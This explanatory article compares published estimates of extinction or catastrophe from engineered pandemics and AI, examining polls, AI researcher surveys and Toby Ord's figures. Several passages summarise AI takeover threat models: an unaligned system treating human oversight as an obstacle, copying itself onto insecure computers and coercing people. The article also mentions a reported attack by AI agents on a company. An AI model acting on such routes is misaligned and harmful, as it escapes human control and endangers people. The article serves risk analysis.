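# Published probabilities of engineered-pandemic and AI catastrophe compared

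## What the probabilities refer to

Since 2008, researchers and forecasting groups have published probabilities that an engineered pathogen will wipe out humanity, or kill a very large part of it, within about a century. An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that people have deliberately altered or built. The same publications usually also give a probability for artificial intelligence (AI). Readers compare the two because funders and governments with limited money want to know which danger to work on first. The numbers come mostly from existential risk research, a small academic field that has grown up over the last two decades and studies what could permanently end human civilisation.

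A figure such as "2% by 2100" is shorthand for the chance that someone has assigned, by some method, to a particular outcome from a particular cause over a particular period. Two such figures may differ because the estimators disagree about the danger, or only because one meant extinction and the other meant a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Aird (2020), who gathered the published estimates into an open database, warned users that it is often hard to be sure exactly what an estimator was estimating. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found the same problem when they reviewed 66 sources. Some authors estimated extinction, others estimated a lesser catastrophe, and others never specified the severity.

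### Outcomes

Extinction means that no humans are left. The Forecasting Research Institute also counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The difference hardly ever matters, but it could have in the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, the cult hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If it had succeeded, humanity would have survived under the plain definition but possibly not under the tournament's.

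An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives an example without extinction, in which a pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level and no advanced civilisation ever emerges again. Greaves also argues that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if some other kind of being with the same intelligence and capacity for a good life replaced us.

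Whether such cases count as existential catastrophes depends partly on one's values. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, a follow-up to their review, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) raised the concern that "existential catastrophe" can be both a normative and a non-normative term, so two people could agree on every event and still disagree on whether it qualified. Such cases can also be much harder to confirm than outcomes defined by a head count. In another of Greaves's examples, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, but an observer living just after the takeover could not know that it was permanent.

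A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills more than a stated number or share of people, but the threshold varies widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition set at 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another set at 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, or between 1% and 5% of those then alive, so it meets the first definition but not the second. With about 8 billion people alive today, the 10% threshold is about 80 times the 10-million threshold. The XPT's organisers also used 10%, and required the deaths to fall within five years.

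For any single cause and period, extinction cannot be more probable than the death of a tenth of humanity, because any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth. Existential catastrophe, however, could be more probable than global catastrophe, because a permanent world dictatorship might kill relatively few people. This probably matters more for AI than for disease, since a pathogen does its damage by killing, or by causing a collapse that kills, whereas an AI system in permanent control of the world might leave most people alive. Moving from "extinction" to "existential catastrophe" may therefore raise the AI figure more than the pandemic figure.

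### Causes

A natural pandemic comes from a pathogen that nobody has altered. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that one could be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible pathway. The disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of those infected. Engineered pathogens are a concern because biotechnology may produce agents more dangerous than natural ones, and may eventually put them within reach of small groups. A probability given only for "pandemics" can cover both natural and engineered ones. Aird could not tell whether one much-cited estimate covered only natural outbreaks or also the accidental release of engineered agents.

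"Engineered" describes where the pathogen came from and leaves open what anybody intended. A laboratory worker who catches a modified virus and carries it home could start an engineered pandemic by accident. A terrorist who spreads an unmodified germ commits a deliberate attack with a natural pathogen. The XPT's organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately, and they put further questions on laboratory escapes and on the use of bioweapons, whose answers appear in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

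The cause of a catastrophe may be hard to isolate. ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that disease would most plausibly lead to extinction through one or more pathogens combined with something else. If a pandemic cut off food, water and power, and most of the deaths came from hunger, a forecaster would have to decide whether to attribute those deaths to the pathogen.

The AI figures need similar care, since ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes by which AI might lead to global catastrophe. First, people might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or it might contribute to a military escalation. Second, it might speed up other sciences, including bioscience, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Third, people might lose control of a system with superhuman abilities in reasoning and planning. If that system were unaligned, meaning that its goals did not match human goals and values, it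 might treat human oversight as an obstacle and destroy humanity out of indifference, much as a construction firm destroys an anthill. ÓhÉigeartaigh links this third route most directly to extinction.

People misusing AI and AI acting against human control are separate dangers, and published figures do not always cover both. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a figure for "unaligned" AI in 2020, while respondents to a 2008 conference poll answered a question about "superintelligent AI". A pandemic that someone causes with an AI system's help is both an engineered pandemic and an AI catastrophe, so adding a pandemic figure to an AI figure that includes misuse may count it twice.

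### Years

Some authors give an annual probability and others a probability for a century, or for the years up to 2100. The conversion is short. Call the annual probability p. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. If p stays the same, and one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the event happens at some point in those n years is whatever remains:

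1 − (1 − p)^n

One of the conversions in Aird's database is an annual probability of 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of avoiding the event for 100 years is 0.998^100, or about 0.819, so the chance that it happens is 18.1%. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives 20%, which is too high because it counts the full annual risk even for years after humanity would have died out.

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years is accurate enough when the product is small. The result is about a tenth too large when the product is 20% and about a hundredth too large when it is 2%, so the formula is unnecessary below about 5%. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards carry an annual extinction probability below 1 in 870,000. Over a century, that becomes less than 1 in 8,700 by either method. For a risk of 2% a year, multiplication gives an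 impossible 200% over a century, while the formula gives 87%.

Mismatched end dates make little difference to the comparison. "By 2100" meant 92 years in a 2008 forecast and 78 years in a 2022 one, but extending a 2% probability from 92 years to a full century raises it to about 2.2%. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the reverse adjustment for natural plagues, lowering a historical rate of about 25% a century to 20% by 2100.

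The assumption that p stays constant is more doubtful. The danger from engineered pathogens and AI depends on technologies that change from year to year, so the risk in any given year may be far from the annual average calculated from a century-long estimate. The risk also depends on what people do to reduce it. Beard and colleagues interpret the published estimates as based on the assumption that people will keep working to reduce risks about as hard as they did when each estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption generally makes the future look worse than it will be.

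### Opinions and frequencies

The figures come from four kinds of exercise. In a poll, an organiser asks a group of people for their probabilities and usually reports the median. In an author's judgement, one person weighs the evidence and gives a probability, as Ord did in *The Precipice*. In a calculation, an analyst extrapolates from records of past events, or breaks the catastrophe into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. In a forecasting tournament such as the XPT, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a documented record of accurate short-run forecasts, answer the same questions, debate their answers and revise them.

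These probabilities are degrees of belief, not measurements. Seth Baum points out in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply the number. An insurer who says that 2% of houses in a district flood each year has counted floods, while a person who gives extinction a 2% chance is stating a degree of belief. Statisticians recognise both as probabilities, calling the first frequentist and the second Bayesian, and a degree of belief can be well or badly founded.

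The median of many people's estimates describes the group's answers but is not a single belief that the group holds. If 101 people answer and the median is 2%, fifty of them said 2% or less, some perhaps a thousand times less, and fifty said 2% or more. There is a respectable argument for pooling opinions, which Rowe and Beard (2018) trace to Condorcet's jury theorem in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. The theorem holds that a larger group is more likely to be right if each person is a little more likely to be right than wrong and all of them judge independently. For extinction, nobody can show that the respondents meet the first condition, and they are not very independent. Aird notes that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Averaging also does not remove a bias that everybody shares.

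The product of two medians can also differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people each estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. One says 10% and 90%, another 50% and 10%, and the last 90% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the three people's overall estimates are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues give this as a reason for caution when combining two survey medians into a new figure.

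Real frequencies can also be unreliable when an event is rare. Rowe and Beard give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.004 a year and a record 100 years long. The formula above gives a 67% chance that the record contains no such event, so an analyst who looked only at the record would probably underestimate the risk.

### How far scholars trust the figures

In 2018, Rowe and Beard sorted the methods used in this field into groups and rated each one. They published revised ratings with James Fox in 2020. The table gives both sets of ratings for the methods that matter here. Neither paper has a separate row for forecasting tournaments, so the table shows the nearest equivalents, which are superforecasting in 2018 and the weighting of forecasters by their past accuracy in 2020.

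| Method | Rigour: Rowe and Beard | Rigour: Beard and colleagues | Handling of uncertainty: Rowe and Beard | Handling of uncertainty: Beard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| One author's judgement | Low | Low to medium | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from records | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Superforecasting | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Low |

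Two of the ratings changed a lot between 2018 and 2020. Under the 2018 test for uncertainty, a method scored well if it produced a usable number where little is known, which a lone expert can always do. The 2020 test was whether a method helps people state their doubts and overcome their biases, and relying on a lone expert does badly on that test. Extrapolation's rating fell because its clear steps can hide choices that greatly affect the result. Two analyses of the risk from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model, but their probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues rated structured procedures, in which experts see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates, above everything in the table for both rigour and uncertainty. The XPT had some features of these procedures.

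They also found that 45% of their 66 sources, including every source that dealt with AI, rested at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. So in 2020 a reader could check some of the pandemic figures against records of disease, war and laboratory accidents, but had no similar records for the AI figures.

ÓhÉigeartaigh regards the low probability of extinction from natural hazards as fairly well supported, but the probabilities for man-made hazards as far more uncertain. He writes that robust likelihoods are not possible for engineered pathogens. He also thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's numbers, which Ord offered only as the right order of magnitude. He observes that Ord's total for all risks is close to the total from the 2008 poll. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both totals are subjective and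 come from the same small field.

How much this matters depends on what the number is for. Rowe and Beard distinguish prediction, which requires an accurate probability, from setting priorities, which requires only knowing which of two risks is more likely. They also warn against using an estimate outside the context it was made for. The economist Nicholas Stern, for example, produced one of the most widely cited extinction estimates simply to set a discount rate for his work on climate change. Choosing between engineered pandemics and AI is a matter of setting priorities, so a rough ranking would be enough. But Rowe and Beard would use such numbers only to identify risks that may differ by orders of magnitude, and a twofold or threefold difference between two opinions is much smaller than that.

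## Polls of conference participants and AI researchers

### The 2008 Oxford poll

The first widely cited pair of figures comes from an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted the conference. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who worked there, asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers.

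| Cause of the deaths | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Superintelligent AI, total | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, total | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars, total | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism, total | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
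| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely to cause human extinction. This is roughly what one would expect if they believed that evolution seldom produces a germ capable of killing everyone and that a laboratory might produce one.

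The median probability is higher for engineered pandemics than for AI at a million deaths (30% versus 10%) and at a billion deaths (10% versus 5%), but lower for extinction (2% versus 5%). The AI median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. This is somewhat plausible, because a superintelligent system that had escaped human control could search for survivors, whereas a pathogen has to spread from person to person, including to those on remote islands, and runs short of hosts as it kills them.

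Dividing one median by another is unsafe for the same reason as multiplying them, because the middle answers may come from different people. Dividing the 2% for extinction by the 10% for a billion deaths would imply that one in five engineered pandemics that kill a billion people causes extinction. But suppose three respondents put a billion deaths at 4%, 10% and 40%, and extinction at 4%, 0.1% and 2% respectively. The medians are 10% and 2%, as in the poll, yet the three people think that the share of such pandemics ending in extinction is 100%, 1% and 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as grey dots in an appendix, but a reader cannot tell which dots came from the same person. The same doubt applies to the last paragraph's reading of the AI row, although two equal medians are at least suggestive.

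If the causes are independent and nuclear war counts among the wars, the listed risks combine to about 16%, which leaves around 3% of the 19% total for everything else. Some respondents also named other dangers, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids and physics experiments. Molecular nanotechnology, the projected ability to build machines atom by atom, tied with AI for the highest extinction estimate among the listed risks. It attracts far less attention today, so its high ranking partly reflected the concerns of the time.

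Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. One good reason to do so is that they left blank answers out of the medians, while admitting that some blanks might have meant zero. If 30 people filled in a row and ten skipped it because they considered the event impossible, the median for all 40 would fall only a third of the way up the 30 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. Where answers differ by factors of ten or a hundred, that median could be much lower than the reported one. The AI row is probably more prone to this error than the pandemic row, since anyone in 2008 who regarded superintelligence as fantasy had an obvious reason to skip it.

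The report also doesn't give the number of respondents, so readers can't estimate how much chance might have affected the medians. It records no reasons for the answers. All answers counted equally, whatever the respondent's expertise, and participants did not exchange arguments and revise their estimates, as they would have in the structured procedures that Beard and colleagues rated highest. Sandberg and Bostrom mention two likely biases. Unpacking bias is the tendency to assign a danger a higher probability when it is listed separately than when it is included in a general category. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, as they presumably did after several days of lectures on catastrophe.

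The participants were also self-selected. The institute's notice, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), advertised "leading experts", called the subject a neglected area and offered a registration link. People who do not take extinction seriously would not usually travel to Oxford to discuss it. Self-selection therefore probably raised all the extinction estimates, though it may not have changed how participants ranked the risks.

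A less obvious flaw in the comparison is that participants estimated deaths in the single biggest engineered pandemic but total deaths from AI. Five AI disasters that each killed 300,000 people would therefore pass the one-million threshold, but five engineered pandemics of that size would not. Using total deaths for both would raise the pandemic figures and widen the pandemic lead in the million column. It would hardly change the extinction figures, because a single pandemic that killed everyone would count the same either way, and only extinction through several successive pandemics would be counted differently. The mismatch therefore does not explain why AI had the higher extinction estimate.

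Later authors have treated the 2% as much firmer than its origin justifies. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, used it as one starting point for estimating the value of biosecurity spending. People who repeat the figure tend to drop the details and call it an "expert estimate" of the risk from engineered pathogens, when it is the median of best guesses about the single biggest pandemic from an unstated number of conference participants.

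### Surveys of AI researchers

No one has repeated the Oxford poll on the same terms, but much larger surveys have since covered its AI half. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The 2016 respondents considered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The medians in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) were, in that order, 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, even though each person's answers had to add up to 100%,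 because medians calculated separately for each outcome need not add up to 100%.

The 5% for "extremely bad" measures something different from the 5% of 2008. The 2016 respondents divided 100% among the possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, so they took its arrival for granted, while the Oxford participants had to allow for the possibility that superintelligent AI would not exist by 2100. "Extremely bad" can also cover fates short of extinction, and the long run has no end date. Other things being equal, these differences should make the 2016 figure larger. The medians may match by coincidence, or only because 5% is a popular answer among people who think something is unlikely but would not rule it out.

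AI Impacts later added more direct questions. The main one in its October 2023 survey (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023) was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would presumably include a world in which people survive but machines permanently make all the important decisions, so the answers estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, not of extinction alone. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

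Other respondents received slightly different versions of the question. One had a limit of 100 years, and another concerned the chance that human inability to control future AI systems would lead to the same outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives 2023 medians for the four questions that touch on extinction, counting the one with five impacts. The median was 10% for the version about loss of control and 5% for the other three. Every extinction that results from a loss of control over AI also results from AI, so the narrower event cannot be the more probable one. No individual contradicted himself, since different people saw the different versions, but two large groups of the same kind of researcher should have given answers in the right order. Most likely the mention of a mechanism made the disaster easier to picture, which is the sort of bias that Sandberg and Bostrom had warned of in 2008.

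*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' own summary, 68% of participants thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of that 68% still put 5% or more on an extremely bad outcome.

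AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 answers, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean probability was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean among 1,489 respondents was 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also reported a median of 10%, with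 a mean of 18%.

The median answer to the general question doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People asked for a small probability tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few answers change. In 2024, 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher. Had that share been two points lower, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps to 5%. A modest rise in concern between the two surveys is plausible, but the other figures don't suggest that concern doubled.

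The disagreement among respondents is far larger than any change between surveys. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Hanania gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%. The middle half of the researchers' answers therefore covers a 25-fold range, while the Oxford participants' median extinction probabilities for AI and engineered pandemics differed by a factor of only two and a half. Most of the researchers did put the danger above zero, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything.

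#### Who answered, and what they know

AI Impacts chose whom to invite from lists of publications, which is a much better method than polling whoever comes to a conference on catastrophe. A poll at a Harvard event on AI risk suggests how much this can matter. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference to self-selection and other factors, including a change in the wording, answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Given the size of the gap, self-selection probably accounts for more than a small part of it.

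About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not respond, so the results could be biased even if the invitation list was good. The 51% who gave a probability of at least 10% were about 760 people, or just under 4% of the addresses. The published median is too high if people who worry about AI are keener to answer questions about it, or if the busiest researchers, or those most enthusiastic about building the technology, worry least and ignore the invitation. It could also be too low. AI Impacts paid participants in 2023, which should have brought in some people without strong feelings, but payment does not remove the problem.

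According to Portfolio, the surveyors think staff at the most advanced AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Whether this raises or lowers the survey's estimates is unclear. The non-profit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. However, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented among them, so this small group of volunteers cannot make up for the staff missing from the survey.

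More than 18 months passed between the survey and its publication, so the answers predate the incidents that intensified the debate in 2026, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. A new survey might well produce higher figures, but it might also produce similar ones, since the mean changed little between 2023 and 2024.

AI researchers' forecasts about AI also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In December 2024 the respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the even-chance date was 2098. The 56-year gap is puzzling because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, and Portfolio notes that the surveyors do not know the reason for it. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario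 Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that these surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers who expect powerful AI soon may fear it more or like it more, so even if they are known to be over-represented, the extinction figure could be too high or too low.

People who design neural networks know a lot about how the systems work and how fast they improve, but whether a hostile system could defeat governments and armies, and then kill the last survivors, depends as much on the rest of the world as on AI. The surveys are good evidence that a large share of publishing AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they are weak measurements of the danger itself. The surveyors caution that even experts may be inaccurate about a future without precedent.

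### Polls on engineered pathogens and biological attack

No organisation appears to have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading virology or microbiology journals about how likely an engineered pathogen is to end humanity. The Oxford participants' 2% estimate has therefore not been followed by a larger survey of the same kind, while their AI estimate has been followed by four.

Biosecurity specialists have answered polls about less severe events. In 2015, Boddie and colleagues asked a group of them how likely a biological attack was. Such an attack need not involve an engineered pathogen or start a pandemic. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 were a biological attack, and they killed five people with a bacterium that does not normally pass from person to person. An expert could think another such attack almost certain within a decade and still consider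 extinction by pathogen close to impossible. Deriving a probability of extinction from a probability of attack also requires estimates of how often an attack spreads, how far it spreads and whether anyone survives it. Most of the disagreement about engineered pandemics concerns those later steps, which the specialists in such a poll do not estimate.

In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers rated how much concern various scenarios for the next 30 years deserved. Around 70% thought substantial or extreme concern was justified about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, Portfolio reports. The share was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 83% for false information, the highest of any scenario. This evidence suggests that more AI researchers worry about people using AI to make a pathogen than about an AI with badly set goals.

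The comparison is weak evidence about extinction risk, however. Concern mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be, and respondents could be concerned without imagining a virus that kills everybody. A person could be extremely concerned about an attack that kills 10,000 people, think it much more probable than a machine takeover, and still consider AI the greater threat to the species. That would match the Oxford pattern, with pathogens ahead for smaller disasters and AI ahead for the largest. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry in a free-text answer. This is consistent with a median of 10% on the AI Impacts question, because people do not usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by deaths.

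A study from late 2025 used a better procedure but measured an even less suitable outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi exercise with 272 AI experts, who answered, learned how the others had answered and then reconsidered. They judged that, if business went on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The five categories they considered most severe included weapons and cyberattacks, which covers biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons.

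That "more than 10%" is not directly comparable with the Oxford participants' 30% for an engineered pandemic that kills a million people, because the Delphi experts' examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss above 100 billion dollars as well as more than a million deaths. A bad enough cyberattack could do that much financial damage without killing anyone. The category that includes biological weapons also covers so many other things that nobody can extract a figure for pathogens from it. The respondents were again specialists in AI. Hardly anyone had polled people who study pathogens on the risk of extinction until the 2022 tournament, which put questions about both dangers to specialists in each.

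## Estimates in The Precipice and other books and reports

The best-known pair of figures since the Oxford poll comes from *The Precipice* (March 2020) by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University. The book includes a table of his own best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a long interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers most of the table, and Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) has the remaining rows.

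| Cause | Ord's probability over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
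| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the causes are independent, the rows combine to about 18%, which is consistent with Ord's total of 1 in 6 given how heavily he rounded. AI makes up more than half of the total and engineered pandemics about a fifth. Ord's estimates for these two risks are higher than the Oxford medians of 5% and 2%, as one would expect because they cover a broader outcome and a slightly longer period. His estimate for AI is 3 times his estimate for engineered pandemics, compared with 2.5 times for the Oxford medians.

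Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, though even his interviewers called them chances of extinction. He dates a catastrophe from the point of no return. If an asteroid were on its way, for example, the catastrophe would happen when it became too late to deflect it or to stockpile food, even if the impact came years later. An AI catastrophe would presumably date from the day nobody could any longer remove the system from power, even if it had not killed anyone.

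The estimates in Ord's table assume that humanity will respond to these risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, and that he expects warnings and near misses to shock people into roughly halving it. Beard and colleagues read the published estimates as assuming a constant effort to reduce risk, which does not fit Ord's table. His assumption also makes the table harder to use for setting priorities, because a cause may rank low only because he expects other people to deal with it. He did not divide the 1 in 3 among the causes, so readers cannot tell whether he expects more of the reduction to come from pandemics or from AI.

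Ord said in the interview that he had tried to separate these personal estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that readers of the chapters need not accept them. He gave numbers because a word like "serious" could mean a one-in-a-million chance or a far higher one. In the table's caption, he wrote that the estimates show the right order of magnitude, but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

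Ord's estimates for his two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics, differ by a factor of 3, the same as his margin of error for each. If the pandemic figure is three times too low, the two risks are equal. If the AI figure is also three times too high, pandemics are three times as dangerous as AI. If both errors run the other way, AI is 27 times as dangerous. Either risk could therefore be the larger one within Ord's margins. Aird thought even those margins too narrow, and would have expected uncertainty about the order of magnitude to remain after any amount of research on a subject like this.

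### From natural pandemics to 1 in 30

Ord's argument about engineered pandemics starts from natural ones. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the extinction risk had been 1% a century throughout, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 540 million, so the natural risk must have been far lower. At 1 in 2,000 a century, the chance would have been 37%, so survival would not have been surprising, and Ord uses that rate as his rough ceiling. He judges the total risk from all natural causes to be not much above 1 in 10,000 a century.

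Conditions are different now than in most of those centuries. People live closer together and travel more, but they also understand germs, have antibiotics and quarantine, and occupy far more of the planet. Ord could not say which changes matter more, and he kept his estimate of the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000.

This track record is much less reassuring about permanent collapse than about extinction, because civilisation is young. By the same rough rule, fifty centuries of cities and writing are consistent with a risk of up to 2% a century, and two centuries of industry with a risk of up to 50%. Since Ord's figures include permanent collapse, the fossil record limits only part of what he estimates.

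Ord's main reason for rating the risk from engineered pandemics more than 300 times higher than the risk from natural ones is intent. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and it favours killing the host only where that helps them spread, whereas a person building a weapon wants the deaths. Ord described three possible sources to Wiblin and colleagues, in order of increasing will to destroy and decreasing resources. The first is scientists doing gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. They mean no harm, and Ord thought little of the risk came from them because the pathogens they produce are only somewhat worse than wild strains. Military programmes have tried to make diseases much worse, though a government normally wants its own population to survive. A cult might want to kill everyone but has far less money and skill than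 an army.

Ord nevertheless guessed that, over the whole century, more of the risk comes from small groups than from states, because he expects biotechnology to spread. Students can sometimes do work that needed a Nobel prize-winner only a few years earlier, and he cited two recent gene-editing techniques for which this took about a year. As the number of capable people grows by a factor of thousands or millions, the chance that one of them wants to end the world also grows.

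The reasoning can be written as a simple formula, although Ord does not write it out. If N people are able to build such a weapon, and each has a small independent chance q of wanting to use it on everyone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is one in ten million, that chance is about 1 in 10,000 with 1,000 capable people and about 9.5% with a million. The result depends on N and q, which nobody has measured for the present, let alone for the 2080s. The formula also covers only the chance that someone is both able and willing to use the weapon. For a catastrophe to follow, that person would have to succeed and the rest of the world would have to fail to stop the disease.

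The interview does not show how these considerations lead to an estimate of 1 in 30. They are good reasons to think engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, perhaps much more, but they are about as consistent with an estimate of 1 in 300.

### The two factors behind 1 in 10

For AI, Ord does give some arithmetic. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years at about 50%, and the chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

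Ord based the 50% on his knowledge of the field, surveys of AI experts and surveys of the public, which all pointed to about the same number. The survey evidence is weaker than that agreement suggests. In a critical essay, Fodor (2020) quotes two results that the book takes from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, one in the main text and the other in a footnote. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138. The first date implies a chance well above 50% within Ord's century, and the second implies a chance below 50%. The two dates from the December 2024 survey, 2042 and 2098, both fall within that century. Raising Ord's first factor from 50% to 75% on that evidence and keeping his second would give 15%.

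To reach the 20%, Ord first observes that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together. A more intelligent machine would take that advantage away. He then notes that the people trying to make AI systems share human values find the task extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so he thinks it is hard to justify more than 80% confidence that all will go well.

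Ord argues that an AI system could gain power without a body. He says that Hitler and Stalin rose from ordinary individuals to control a large share of the world's military strength, mostly by influencing other people. A system on the internet could copy itself to millions of badly protected computers, then get people to act for it by paying, threatening or tempting them.

He also expects developers to disagree about the danger, and he expects those who think it is small to take the risk under economic or military pressure. An obvious danger would be easier to avoid, but he doubts the arguments will ever be clear enough to stop everybody.

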